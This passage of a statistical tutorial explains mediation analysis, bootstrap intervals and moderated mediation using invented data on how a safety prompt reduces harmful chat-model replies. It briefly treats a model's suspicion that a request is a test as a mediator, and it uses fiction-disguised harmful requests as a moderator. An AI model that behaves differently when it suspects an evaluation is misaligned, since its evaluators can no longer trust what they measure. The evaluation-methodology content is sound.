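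To split that total into direct and indirect effects, the evaluator has to calculate the probability of a harmful reply under a combination that never occurred. If the prompt were on but recognition stayed at 0.3, that probability would be 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31. The direct effect is then 0.31 − 0.44 = −0.13, and the indirect effect, through the rise in recognition, is the remaining −0.12. Alternatively, the prompt could stay off while recognition rose to 0.7, which gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36. The indirect effect is then 0.36 − 0.44 = −0.08 and the direct effect is −0.17, which also add up to −0.25.

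A regression can reproduce these figures if it includes the product of X and M:

Y = 0.5 − 0.1X − 0.2M − 0.1XM

Write a for the a-path and c′, b and d for the coefficients on X, M and XM. Imai and colleagues give the effects, for x = 0 or 1, as

indirect effect = a(b + dx)

direct effect = c′ + d × (mean of M when X = x)

Setting x to 0 in both formulas gives −0.08 and −0.13, and setting it to 1 gives −0.12 and −0.17. Each split therefore combines one effect at x = 0 with the other at x = 1. The coefficient of −0.1 on X is the effect of the prompt on requests whose harm the model fails to recognise, not the direct effect in either split.

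If the evaluator leaves out the XM term and the arms are equal in size, the regression estimates the b-path as −0.25, halfway between the two true values. It then gives an indirect effect of −0.10 and a direct effect of −0.15. These also sum to −0.25, so the regression output does not show that the prompt has changed the effect of recognition.

Which split to report depends on the decision. As Pearl explains, the −0.12 is the part of the gain that would disappear if the prompt no longer raised recognition. The −0.08 is the gain from raising recognition alone, without the prompt's other effects. An operator who wants to replace the prompt with a separate tool for improving recognition should use the −0.08.

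The gap can be much wider. In Pearl's hypothetical trial, a drug raises the recovery rate from 24% to 70% and also stimulates an enzyme. Without the rise in the enzyme, the drug would lose 14 percentage points of its 46-point gain, but the rise alone would add only 3.5. A doctor who saw only the 14-point figure might replace the drug with another way to stimulate the enzyme and lose nearly all of the benefit.

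### The mediation formula and simulation

Pearl's mediation formula extends this arithmetic to a mediator with any number of values:

natural direct effect = Σₘ {E[Y | X=1, M=m] − E[Y | X=0, M=m]} × P(M=m | X=0)

natural indirect effect = Σₘ E[Y | X=0, M=m] × {P(M=m | X=1) − P(M=m | X=0)}

To estimate the direct effect, the evaluator compares the arms at each level of recognition and averages the differences, weighting each level by how often it occurs with the prompt off. To estimate the indirect effect, the evaluator keeps the off arm's average outcome at each level and replaces the off arm's frequency of each level with the on arm's. In the yes-or-no case, the indirect effect is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.7) + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = −0.08. With measured confounders, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each combination of their values and averages the results. *Optimal tests of the composite null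 hypothesis arising in mediation analysis* (2021) notes that the indirect effect reduces to the product of coefficients when both linear models are correct and have no interaction.

For a continuous recognition score and several covariates, the sum becomes an awkward integral. Imai and colleagues replace it with simulation:

1. Fit a model that predicts the mediator from the intervention and covariates, and another that predicts the outcome from the intervention, mediator and covariates.
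2. Draw a new set of coefficients for both models at random, in proportion to how plausible the data make them.
3. For each request, simulate M(0) and M(1) from the mediator model. Feed them into the outcome model to simulate the harmfulness under each combination, including Y(1, M(0)), and average the differences over requests.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, and report the average effect and its spread. Their R package, *mediation*, uses 1,000 repetitions by default.

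A second version refits both models on bootstrap resamples instead of drawing coefficients. It suits models with no convenient formula for their uncertainty, such as flexible curves. In the job-search trial, a curve suggested that depression began to fall only after confidence passed the midpoint of its scale, although the estimates at the low end were imprecise. The indirect effect changed little, from −0.016 to −0.022. Recognition could have a sharper threshold, with the model refusing only when its reasoning clearly states the harm rather than vaguely hinting at it.

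The same approach can estimate effects on a percentile of the outcome instead of its mean. This helps operators who worry mainly about the worst replies, because a prompt could lower average harmfulness through recognition but leave the most harmful tenth of replies unchanged.

Simulation cannot make up for combinations missing from the data. If nearly every recognition score is above 6 with the prompt on and below 4 with it off, the outcome model's prediction of how the AI would reply with the prompt on and a score of 3 will come from the assumed shape of the line or curve. Evaluators should plot the recognition scores of both arms before trusting any estimate of Y(1, M(0)).

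### Yes-or-no outcomes and logistic regression

Researchers usually analyse a yes-or-no outcome with logistic regression, which models the log-odds of the outcome, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is its probability. The product and difference methods no longer give the same result on this scale. In the next invented example, the prompt has no effect on recognition, and the model recognises the harm in half the requests in each arm.

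| Invented data | Harmful, prompt off | Harmful, prompt on | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm recognised | 50% | 20% | −1.39 |
| Harm not recognised | 80% | 50% | −1.39 |
| All requests | 65% | 35% | −1.24 |

The prompt does not change recognition, so the indirect effect must be zero. But the coefficient on the prompt is −1.24 when the regression omits recognition and −1.39 when it includes it. The difference method therefore estimates an indirect effect of −1.24 − (−1.39) = +0.15, which would mean that the prompt made replies more harmful by changing recognition.

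There is no confounding in this table. The discrepancy arises because log-odds are *non-collapsible*, which means that the change for a mixed group is not an average of the changes within its parts, even when the parts are equally common in both arms. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so mixing groups with different probabilities pulls the overall coefficient towards zero. Changes in probability do not have this problem, and the prompt lowers the chance of a harmful reply by 30 percentage points in every row.

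When recognition really is a mediator, the change in the coefficient combines mediation with this stretching, and the coefficient alone does not reveal how much is due to each. The product method gives the right answer of zero in this example, but Imai and colleagues show that in general neither method consistently estimates the natural indirect effect from logistic or probit regressions. (Probit is a close relative of logistic regression.)

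Ratios of logistic coefficients can mislead too. Pearl considers a logistic model in which the a-path, the b-path and the direct path all have coefficients of 0.5. The usual ratio is 0.25/0.75, so a third of the effect is "mediated" whatever the baseline rate (how common the outcome is without the intervention). When effects are measured in probabilities, the mediated share depends on that rate. With a baseline of 12%, his formulas imply that the mediated path alone would produce 28% of the total effect and that blocking it would remove 39%. With a baseline of 88%, the figures are 40% and 27%. Two chat models with identical coefficients could therefore have different mediated shares just because one complies with more harmful requests before the intervention.

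An evaluator can still fit the data with logistic regression, and should then use the fitted model to predict probabilities for each combination of prompt and recognition. The mediation formula or the simulation converts these probabilities into effects in percentage points. The evaluator can also use ratios of probabilities, which multiply instead of adding, as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains. In the earlier yes-or-no case, the total ratio of 0.19/0.44, or 0.43, is the product of a direct ratio of 0.31/0.44 and an indirect ratio of 0.19/0.31.

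A yes-or-no mediator with a numerical outcome is easier to handle. If the outcome model is linear and has no interaction between the intervention and the mediator, the indirect effect is the b-path times the change in the probability of recognition, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

### Paired prompts

In a paired design, the a-path is the average change in recognition, ΔM. Regressing the change in harmfulness, ΔY, on ΔM gives the b-path only if it is the same in both conditions. Charles Judd, Kenny and Gary McClelland relaxed that condition in 2001 by adding a term equivalent to the request's average recognition score over the two conditions, M̄. Amanda Montoya and Hayes later recast their model as a path analysis, which expresses the result as direct and indirect effects:

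ΔY = c′ + b ΔM + d(M̄ − mean of M̄) + error

To see why this works, suppose that harmfulness is g₀ + b₀M with the prompt off and g₁ + b₁M with it on. Subtracting one from the other gives

ΔY = (g₁ − g₀) + ½(b₀ + b₁) ΔM + (b₁ − b₀) M̄

The coefficient b estimates the average of the two b-paths, and d estimates the difference between them. The indirect effect is b times the average ΔM, and the direct effect is the intercept c′. When the prompt and recognition interact, each effect has two possible values, and these estimates are the midpoints. In the earlier yes-or-no case, the indirect effect would be −0.10 and the direct effect would be −0.15.

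A nonzero d doesn't necessarily indicate an interaction. Requests with a high M̄ tend to be blatant, and if the prompt works better on blatant requests for some other reason, d will differ from zero even though the two b-paths are equal. If the model already refuses a request without the prompt, harmfulness can't fall any further, however much recognition rises. A set with many such requests will also make the b-path look weaker than it is on requests where the prompt can reduce harmfulness.

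### Several mediators

The direct effect of −4 in the running example includes every route that does not pass through recognition. The evaluator can learn more about those routes by measuring a second mediator. Suppose the evaluator also scores S, how strongly the model suspects that the request is a test, and S averages 2 with the prompt off and 3 with it on.

The two mediators may act in parallel, with the prompt raising each one separately:

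S = 2 + X

Y = 66 − X − 5M − 3S

Or they may act in sequence. A model that recognises a blatantly harmful request may suspect a test for that very reason:

S = 0.5 + 0.5M

Y = 61.5 − 4X − 3.5M − 3S

In each version, the effect along a route is the product of its coefficients. For the route through recognition and then suspicion, the effect is 2 × 0.5 × −3 = −3.

| Invented data | In parallel | In sequence |
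|---|---|---|
| Through recognition only | −10 | −7 |
| Through suspicion only | −3 | 0 |
| Through recognition, then suspicion | 0 | −3 |
| Direct effect | −1 | −4 |
| Total effect | −14 | −14 |

If the evaluator ignores suspicion, both versions give the original regression, Y = 60 − 4X − 5M. In the parallel version, most of the apparent direct effect is due to suspicion. In the sequential version, part of the apparent effect of recognition is due to suspicion, and that part may disappear in ordinary use.

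The regressions can show that recognition and suspicion rise together within an arm, but not which comes first. The evaluator has to determine the order from the timing of the measurements or from an experiment. Analysing each mediator separately and adding the results does not avoid this problem, because it would count the route through both mediators twice.

If suspicion comes first and affects both recognition and the reply, it confounds the b-path from recognition to the reply. The evaluator cannot adjust for suspicion like a baseline feature, because the prompt changes it. Estimating one combined indirect effect through suspicion and recognition is often more defensible than estimating a separate effect through each.

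When routes interact, the split between them can depend on the order in which they are switched on. A single mediator gives two routes, and switching them on in different orders produced the two splits of −0.25. Two mediators in sequence give four routes and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, each of which can produce a different split. *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators* (2020) instead uses separate terms for the interactions, which avoids choosing an order but leaves more quantities to estimate and explain.

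### The share mediated

The share mediated is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the running example it is −10/−14, or 71%. It is easy to quote but unreliable when the total effect is small.

The share mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, can be meaningless when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In the invented example of the prompt with the detailed list, the indirect effect was −10 and the direct effect was +9, so the total was −1 and the share was 1,000%. If the direct effect were +11 instead, a change of only 2 points on a 100-point scale, the total would be +1 and the share would be −1,000%. *Omitting continuous covariates in binary regression models* (2023) calls the share meaningful when all the effects have the same sign.

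Even when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign, the estimated share mediated is unreliable if the total effect is uncertain. Imai and colleagues also estimated the share of the workshops' effect on employment that came through confidence. The direct and indirect estimates were both positive, and the share was 5.8%. But the interval for the total effect included zero, and the interval for the share ran from −10.4% to 30.0%, so the data were compatible with confidence explaining nearly a third of the effect, explaining none of it, or working against it.

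When the prompt and recognition interact, the mediated share also depends on how the indirect effect is defined. In the yes-or-no case, the share is 32% if the indirect effect is −0.08 and 48% if it is −0.12. Imai and colleagues average the two indirect effects before dividing by the total effect, which gives 40%.

Comparing the mediated share of an effect across models can mislead even when each share is well estimated. Suppose a safety prompt lowers harmfulness by 20 points in one model, 10 of them through recognition, and by 5 points in another, 4.5 of them through recognition. The mediated share is 50% in the first model and 90% in the second, but the reduction through recognition is more than twice as large in the first. Evaluators should therefore report the direct and indirect effects in the units of the outcome, and add the share only when both effects have the same sign and the total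 effect is clearly different from zero.

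## Bootstrapping the indirect effect

The indirect effect of −10 points in the invented running example comes from 100 requests, and another 100 would give a somewhat different figure. Suppose the standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling, is 0.4 for the a-path of 2.0 and 1.5 for the b-path of −5.0. The evaluator has to use these to calculate a confidence interval for the indirect effect, which is the product of the two paths.

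Michael Sobel published the classic formula in 1982:

SE(ab) = √[a² SE(b)² + b² SE(a)²] = √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.6

The Sobel test divides the indirect effect by this standard error and compares the result, −2.8, with a normal curve. The matching 95% interval is −10 ± 1.96 × 3.6, or about −17.1 to −2.9.

A symmetric interval does not suit a product. If a comes out two standard errors too high, at 2.8, and b two standard errors too strong, at −8, the product is −22.4, which is 12.4 points from −10. If both miss by the same amount in the other direction, at 1.2 and −2, the product is −2.4, only 7.6 points away. Estimates of the indirect effect therefore have a longer tail on the side away from zero. If the two estimates are independent and each follows a normal curve, the skewness of their product (which would be 0 for a symmetric distribution) is

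6ab SE(a)² SE(b)² / [a² SE(b)² + b² SE(a)² + SE(a)² SE(b)²]^(3/2) ≈ −0.44

The middle 95% of that distribution runs from about −17.9 to −3.6, so both ends of the Sobel interval are too close to zero. In the simulations in *The Distribution of the Product Explains Normal Theory Mediation Confidence Interval Estimation*, intervals of this kind missed the true effect more often as the skewness grew, and the misses were split less evenly between intervals that were too high and intervals that were too low.

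Here the interval excludes zero with either method. With weaker evidence, the result can depend on the method. If each path were 2.5 standard errors from zero, the Sobel statistic would be 2.5/√2, or about 1.8, which is not significant. Yet the product of two normal variables with means 2.5 standard deviations from zero would have the wrong sign only about 1.2% of the time.

### Resampling the requests

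With the bootstrap, the evaluator estimates the spread of the indirect effect from the data instead of from a formula:

1. Draw 50 requests at random from each arm, putting each one back before the next draw. Some requests will appear two or three times and more than a third will not appear at all. Each request keeps its own recognition and harmfulness scores.
2. Fit both regressions to this resample and multiply the a-path by the b-path.
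3. Repeat the first two steps 5,000 times.
4. Sort the 5,000 products and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

This is the *percentile* interval. It does not require symmetry or normally distributed scores, which helps because harmfulness scores often cluster at 0 when a model refuses. The same 5,000 resamples give an interval for anything the evaluator can calculate from the regressions, including the direct effect and the index of moderated mediation.

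In each bootstrap resample, the evaluator should recalculate every quantity that was estimated from data. For example, if the analysis divides the indirect effect by the judge's reliability of 0.7, the evaluator should also resample the runs used to estimate that reliability. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow, because it will leave out the uncertainty in the 0.7. With logistic regression, some resamples may contain no harmful replies in one arm, and the model then has no finite solution. The evaluator should report how many resamples failed, since dropping them removes the cases in which the intervention looked most effective.

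The *bias-corrected* interval uses different percentiles when the original estimate is not the median of the resampled ones. Let z₀ be the point on a standard normal curve that has the same share of the curve below it as the share of resampled estimates below the original. The ends of the interval are then the percentiles

Φ(2z₀ − 1.96) and Φ(2z₀ + 1.96)

where Φ converts a point on the curve back into a proportion. If the resampled products in the running example follow the skewed distribution described above, about 47% of them fall below −10. That makes z₀ about −0.075, and the ends move to the 1.7th and 96.5th percentiles.

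| Invented data | 95% interval for the indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Sobel | −17.1 to −2.9 |
| Percentile bootstrap | −17.9 to −3.6 |
| Bias-corrected bootstrap | −18.6 to −4.0 |

The *BCa* (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval also adjusts for a standard error that changes with the size of the effect. The evaluator estimates this adjustment by leaving out one request at a time.

Two other methods need no resampling. For a *Monte Carlo* interval, the evaluator draws many values of a and b from normal distributions with the estimated means and standard errors, multiplies each pair, and takes the percentiles of the products. In the running example this gives −17.9 to −3.6 again. A reader can calculate this interval from a published table without the raw data, because it needs only the two coefficients and their standard errors. Under the *joint-significance test*, which is simpler, the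 indirect effect is significant if the a-path and the b-path are each significant. The test's p-value is the larger of the two paths' p-values. In the running example the paths are 5.0 and 3.3 standard errors from zero, so the indirect effect easily passes. But the test gives no interval, so it doesn't show how large or small the effect might be.

### False positives and power

*Correcting the Bias Correction for the Bootstrap Confidence Interval in Mediation Analysis* (Tibbe and Montoya, 2022) compares bootstrap intervals on simulated data, with 1,000 datasets for each combination of path sizes and sample size. The paths are in standard-deviation units, in which 0.14 is conventionally small, 0.39 medium and 0.59 large. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that excluded zero. This share is the power when both paths are nonzero. If either path is zero, there is no indirect effect, so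 the share is the false-positive rate and should be 5%.

| True a and b | Sample size | Percentile | Bias-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0 and 0.39 | 100 | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| 0 and 0.14 | 500 | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| 0.39 and 0.39 | 50 | 50.1% | 60.7% |
| 0.39 and 0.39 | 75 | 80.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.14 and 0.14 | 500 | 74.9% | 82.3% |

The bias-corrected interval had a false-positive rate above 7.5% in 8 of the 35 conditions without an indirect effect, and the percentile interval in none. The bias-corrected interval's extra power seems to come from the same tendency to exclude zero too readily. When Tibbe and Montoya lowered the confidence level of the percentile interval to 91.2%, to match the bias-corrected interval's worst false-positive rate, the percentile interval had more power in all but six conditions. That comparison somewhat favors the percentile interval, since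 the bias-corrected interval's false-positive rate was usually lower than its worst. The bias-corrected interval still had one advantage in that its misses were more evenly split between too high and too low.

*Permutation-based methods for mediation analysis in studies with small sample sizes* compared the methods in four conditions without an indirect effect, chosen because they had caused problems for other tests. Both the bias-corrected and the BCa intervals gave too many false positives in all four, and the percentile interval did best of the three bootstraps. An evaluator who wants to claim that a safety prompt works through recognition should choose the percentile interval before seeing the results. Switching to the bias-corrected interval after the percentile interval has narrowly included zero raises the false-positive rate further.

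*Required Sample Size to Detect the Mediated Effect* (Fritz and MacKinnon, 2007) gives the number of observations, here requests, that six tests need to reach 80% power. When both paths are medium-sized, the joint-significance test needs 74 and the percentile bootstrap 78. The bias-corrected bootstrap needs 71, but it has a higher false-positive rate. *A Moderated Mediation Model of Maternal Perinatal Stress, Anxiety, Infant Perceptions* based its sample size on the figure of 71.

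They found that Baron and Kenny's causal steps need 20,886 observations when both paths are small and there is no direct effect, because the total effect that has to reach significance is only 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Fossum and Montoya reran the simulations with new code in *Replication Report* and got 20,802. Most of their other sample sizes were within 5% of the originals.

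For planning, the power of the joint-significance test is roughly the power for the a-path times the power for the b-path. If the path estimates in the running example were the true values, the test would detect the a-path more than 99% of the time and the b-path about 91% of the time, so its power would be about 91%. With 25 requests per arm instead of 50, those rates would fall to about 94% and 65%, and the power to about 62%. The b-path is harder to detect, and a stronger safety prompt would not help much with that.

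Power calculated with the joint-significance test is also a good guide to the percentile bootstrap's power, at least for well-behaved data. In *When to Use Different Inferential Methods for Power Analysis and Data Analysis*, sample sizes that gave the joint-significance test 80% power gave the percentile bootstrap between 79.0% and 82.2%. Calculating power for one sample size took under a second with the joint test and more than 24 hours with the bootstrap. But the two methods could disagree widely when the errors were skewed or had unequal variances. A safety prompt that turns most replies into refusals will make harmfulness much less variable in the arm that receives it, so the evaluator should check the final sample size by bootstrapping simulated data that resemble a pilot run.

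### When both paths are near zero

In the simulations with both true paths at zero, the percentile interval excluded zero in at most 0.4% of datasets, far below the intended 5%. We can see why from the joint-significance test, which requires both paths to be significant. If only the a-path is zero and the b-path is large, the test gives a false positive whenever the a-path is significant by chance, which happens 5% of the time. If both paths are zero, both must be significant by chance, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

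A related problem with the bootstrap is that the resampled products are on average too spread out when both paths are zero. In that case, the error in the estimated product shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample grows, rather than 1/√n as it does when at least one path differs from zero. But the resamples scatter around the estimated paths, which are never exactly zero.

He and colleagues (2023) proposed an *adaptive bootstrap* to deal with this. In each resample, the method checks whether the estimates of both paths are within a threshold number of standard errors of zero, in both the original data and the resample. If they are, it replaces the usual bootstrap statistic with one designed for when both paths are zero. Otherwise it uses the ordinary bootstrap. In theory the threshold may grow with the sample size, as long as it grows more slowly than √n, but a fixed threshold of 2 has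 worked well in simulations. Chen, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Copula Structural Equation Models for Mediation Pathway Analysis*, tested the method on simulated samples of 500. It kept the false-positive rate at the intended level whether one path or both were zero, and it detected weak indirect effects more often than the ordinary bootstrap. Their R package, *abima*, implements the method for linear and generalized linear models.

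*Bootstrap Model-Based Constrained Optimization Tests of Indirect Effects* (Tofighi, 2020) presents a test that fits the model to the data twice, once with the indirect effect fixed at zero and once without that restriction. The test then uses the bootstrap to judge whether the unrestricted fit is better by more than chance. In small samples, its false-positive rate was closer to the intended rate than that of tests based on confidence intervals.

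For a single mediator chosen in advance, an overcautious test has less power but does not increase false positives, so the percentile interval remains a sensible default. The newer tests are more useful for screening dozens of candidate mediators, most of which are probably unrelated to either the intervention or the reply.

### What to resample in an AI evaluation

The bootstrap simulates repeating the study, so the evaluator should resample whatever would be new in a repeat. In most evaluations, that means resampling requests and keeping all the runs sampled for each request together.

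Resampling single outputs can make an interval far too narrow. In the earlier invented arm, with 50 requests and ten samples of each, the mean harmfulness had a variance of 6.2 and so a standard error of 2.5. Resampling the 500 outputs as if they were unrelated amounts to dividing the total variance of 400 (300 between requests and 100 within them) by 500, which gives a variance of 0.8 and a standard error of 0.9. The interval will be little more than a third of its proper width.

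In a paired design, the bootstrap should resample requests and keep each request's runs from both conditions together. Resampling the two conditions separately usually makes the interval for the a-path too wide, because the differences between requests no longer cancel. Related requests should also be resampled together. If the evaluator wrote 20 harmful requests and had a language model paraphrase each one five times, the bootstrap should resample the 20 groups of paraphrases, not the 100 paraphrases individually.

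Power calculations must also account for this grouping. In *Sample size determination for mediation analysis of longitudinal data*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2018) used simulations to estimate the sample sizes needed when researchers measure the same people repeatedly. They varied the number of measurements per person and how similar those measurements were. Repeated samples from one request are closely similar to this, although runs in separate conversations have no order in time.

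### Few models, many requests

Resampling requests is enough to support a claim about one model, but a claim about chat models in general requires a sample of models, and evaluators rarely have many. Some published analyses of AI systems have resampled items and others have resampled clusters defined by model and configuration, so they support different claims.

Suppose the evaluator repeats the study on five models and gets indirect effects of −10, −4, −7, −12 and −2, with a mean of −7. If the evaluator resamples the five models with replacement, the percentile interval runs from about −10 to −4. This interval is too narrow because resampling five values understates the variance of their mean by a fifth, and because it doesn't allow for the uncertainty in the variance, which matters with so few values. The standard small-sample interval uses Student's t distribution with four degrees of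 freedom. It multiplies the standard error of 1.84 by 2.78 and runs from −12.1 to −1.9. If indirect effects across models are normally distributed, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval from five models will contain the true mean only about 85% of the time.

Taking more resamples cannot help, because five models can form only 126 different resamples if order is ignored. Adding configurations of the same five models does not help much either, since a model is likely to behave similarly at different temperature settings. With so few models, the evaluator can either use the t interval or report each model separately, with an interval from resampling its requests, and draw conclusions about those five models only.

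When every request goes to every model, requests and models are *crossed*, and both add uncertainty. Suppose the estimated effect of an intervention varies between requests with a variance of 300 and between models with a variance of 20, and the remaining variance is 100. With 100 requests and five models, the variance of the average effect is

300/100 + 20/5 + 100/500 = 3 + 4 + 0.2 = 7.2

Resampling only the requests leaves out the 4 points that come from the choice of models. With 1,000 requests, the total would still be 4.3, almost all of it due to having only five models.

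To include both sources of variation, the evaluator can resample requests and models independently, then keep every run that pairs a drawn request with a drawn model. If a request is drawn twice and a model three times, each run that pairs them appears six times. This procedure counts the remaining variance about three times, which makes the interval slightly too wide, but here that adds only 0.4 to 7.2. Five models are still too few with this procedure.

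### Many mediators or interventions

Testing several mediators or safety prompts raises the chance of at least one false positive. The 64% chance calculated earlier for 20 independent tests assumes that each has a 5% false-positive rate. The bias-corrected interval's rate reached 8.8% in simulations, which would raise that chance to 84%.

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With ten mediators, the evaluator would report 99.5% intervals instead of 95% intervals. Each endpoint then depends on the most extreme 0.25% of resamples on its side, or about 12 out of 5,000, so it is worth using 20,000 resamples or more.

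Other corrections are less strict. Suppose four safety prompts have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200 for their indirect effects. Bonferroni compares each with 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and only the first prompt passes. *Holm's method* compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first failure, and two prompts pass. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for p-values. The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure compares the p-values, in increasing order, with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, and three prompts pass. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits only the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

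That weaker guarantee is enough for a first screening, such as one of probes on 40 layers of a network, if the evaluator then tests the selected layers on fresh requests. It is too weak to support a claim that a particular safety prompt works through a particular mechanism. Because neighbouring layers tend to give similar readings, Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be. To allow for this, the evaluator can use the same resampled requests for every layer, record the largest standardised error across layers in each resample, and set the width of all the intervals from the 95th percentile of those maxima.

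The correction should cover every analysis that the evaluator could have reported, including the rubrics and layers that showed no effect. Readers cannot apply the correction themselves if the paper leaves those out.

### What the interval leaves out

All these intervals describe sampling error. Increasing the number of resamples from 5,000 to 50,000 only makes the interval's endpoints vary less between runs of the software. Collecting more requests narrows the interval, but around whatever value the regressions estimate, which may not be the true indirect effect.

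Suppose that in the running example, confounding by how blatant the requests are accounts for 3 of the 5 points in the estimated b-path. The true b-path is then −2, and the true indirect effect is 2 × −2 = −4. With 100 requests, the interval of −17.9 to −3.6 just includes −4. With 400 requests, the standard errors halve and the estimate stays at about −10, so the interval shrinks to about −13.7 to −6.7 and excludes −4.

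## Testing whether the mechanism differs across prompts, models and users

The indirect effect of −10 points in the running example is an average over 100 requests, and the effect may vary widely between them. Suppose half the requests in each arm ask outright for something harmful, and the other half disguise it as fiction, for example by asking how a character in a novel would do it. The moderator W is 0 for plain requests and 1 for disguised ones.

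| Invented data | Requests | Mean recognition (M) | Mean harmfulness (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, safety prompt off | 25 | 3 | 45 |
| Plain, safety prompt on | 25 | 6 | 26 |
| Disguised, safety prompt off | 25 | 3 | 45 |
| Disguised, safety prompt on | 25 | 4 | 36 |

The prompt lowers harmfulness by 19 points on plain requests and by 9 on disguised ones. This difference is a *moderated total effect*, and by itself it doesn't show which path differs. The b-path is −5 and the direct effect is −4 for both kinds of request, but the a-path is 3 for plain requests and only 1 for disguised ones. The indirect effects are therefore 3 × −5 = −15 and 1 × −5 = −5. The size of the indirect effect depends on W, which is called *moderated mediation*.

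Indirect effects can differ even when total effects are the same. If the direct effect on disguised requests were −14 instead of −4, the total effect would be −19 for both kinds of request. An evaluator who compared only the totals would miss that the prompt was working mainly through recognition on plain requests and mainly by other routes on disguised ones. Total effects can also differ when indirect effects are the same, because the direct effects differ.

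The right fix also depends on which half of the indirect route differs. Suppose the prompt raised recognition by 2 points for both kinds of request, but the b-path was −8 for plain requests and −2 for disguised ones. The indirect effects would be −16 and −4, much like those above, but now the model would be recognizing the harm in the disguised requests and answering anyway. A separate classifier that flags harmful requests could help with a weak a-path but would do little for a weak b-path, where the operator would need to change how the model responds once it recognizes the harm.

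### The regressions and the index

To let the a-path vary, the evaluator adds W and the product XW to the mediator regression:

M = a₀ + a₁X + a₂W + a₃XW + error

Y = c₀ + c′X + bM + error

The a-path is then a₁ + a₃W, and multiplying it by b gives the *conditional indirect effect*, the indirect effect at a particular value of W. In the running example the fitted equations are M = 3 + 3X − 2XW and Y = 60 − 4X − 5M. (The coefficient a₂ happens to be zero, because recognition without the prompt is the same for both kinds of request.)

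To let the b-path vary, the evaluator keeps the simple mediator regression, with its single a-path a, and changes the outcome regression:

Y = c₀ + c′X + b₁M + b₂W + b₃MW + error

The *index of moderated mediation*, which Hayes introduced in 2015, is the change in the conditional indirect effect when W rises by one unit. In the running example it is a₃b = −2 × −5 = +10, which means that the reduction in harmfulness through recognition is 10 points smaller for disguised requests. If W were the user's age in years, the index would be the change per year, assuming every year makes the same difference.

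Published analyses often identify these regressions by their numbers in PROCESS, Hayes's software.

| PROCESS model | What W changes | Conditional indirect effect | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | a-path | (a₁ + a₃W)b | a₃b |
| 8 | a-path and direct effect | (a₁ + a₃W)b | a₃b |
| 14 | b-path | a(b₁ + b₃W) | ab₃ |

If W changes both the a-path and the b-path, the conditional indirect effect is (a₁ + a₃W)(b₁ + b₃W). This is quadratic in W, so no single index describes how the effect changes with W, and the evaluator has to compare the indirect effects at chosen values of W.

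Model 7 leaves W out of the outcome regression, which is safe only if W affects harmfulness through recognition alone. If a fictional disguise both lowers recognition and makes replies more harmful for some other reason, it confounds the b-path. Model 8 includes W in both regressions and is usually the safer choice.

### Why two separate tests do not compare two groups

Recognition has a standard deviation of 2 within each cell of 25, so the standard error of the a-path is √(4/25 + 4/25) ≈ 0.57 for each kind of request. With the earlier standard error of 1.5 for the b-path, Sobel's formula gives these approximate results.

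| Invented data | Estimate | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect, plain requests | −15 | 5.3 | −2.8 |
| Indirect effect, disguised requests | −5 | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| Index of moderated mediation | +10 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The index tests whether the prompt's indirect effect through recognition differs between plain and disguised requests. Its Monte Carlo interval of about 2 to 22 just excludes zero. Testing each effect separately doesn't compare them. The indirect effect is significant on plain requests and not on disguised ones, but the estimate for disguised requests is −5, with a 95% interval from about −11 to +1, so the prompt may still work through recognition there.

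A small change in the data would make the two results disagree. If the a-path for plain requests were 2.5 instead of 3, the indirect effect would still be significant for plain requests (−12.5, standard error 4.7) and not for disguised ones, but the index would fall to 7.5 and its interval would include zero. With the original paths and four times as many requests, both indirect effects would be significant, but the index would be four standard errors from zero.

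The evaluator should bootstrap the index directly by calculating a₃b in each resample. The two indirect effects use the same estimate of b, so treating them as independent would give a standard error of 6.2 for their difference instead of 5.0.

### A complete analysis of human readers

Park and De Freitas (2026) ran a complete moderated mediation analysis in *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance*. They studied human readers of an advertisement, not language model outputs. "Comment moderation" here means hiding harmful comments, not moderation in the statistical sense.

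In the relevant experiment, 800 people recruited as women in the United States saw an advertisement for a hair dryer from a fictitious brand. The intervention was hiding abusive comments about the brand instead of leaving them visible. The moderator was whether the platform was transparent, meaning it listed the comments the brand had hidden, or opaque, meaning it gave no sign of them. Park and De Freitas randomly assigned both the intervention and the moderator. Participants rated how likely they were to click, then how much they trusted the brand, on scales of about 100 points.

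| | Trust, comments visible | Trust, comments hidden | Click intention, comments visible | Click intention, comments hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque platform | 44.9 | 53.7 | 40.6 | 52.6 |
| Transparent platform | 52.3 | 41.1 | 45.2 | 37.5 |

Hiding the comments raised trust by 8.8 points on the opaque platform and lowered it by 11.2 on the transparent one. Using Model 7 and 10,000 bootstrap resamples, Park and De Freitas estimated indirect effects through brand trust of +8.37 on the opaque platform (95% interval 4.51 to 12.26) and −10.63 on the transparent one (−14.69 to −6.73). The index of moderated mediation, which is the difference between these two effects, was −19.00 (−24.71 to −13.43). Dividing each indirect effect by the corresponding change in trust gives a b-path of about 0.95 points of click intention per point of trust.

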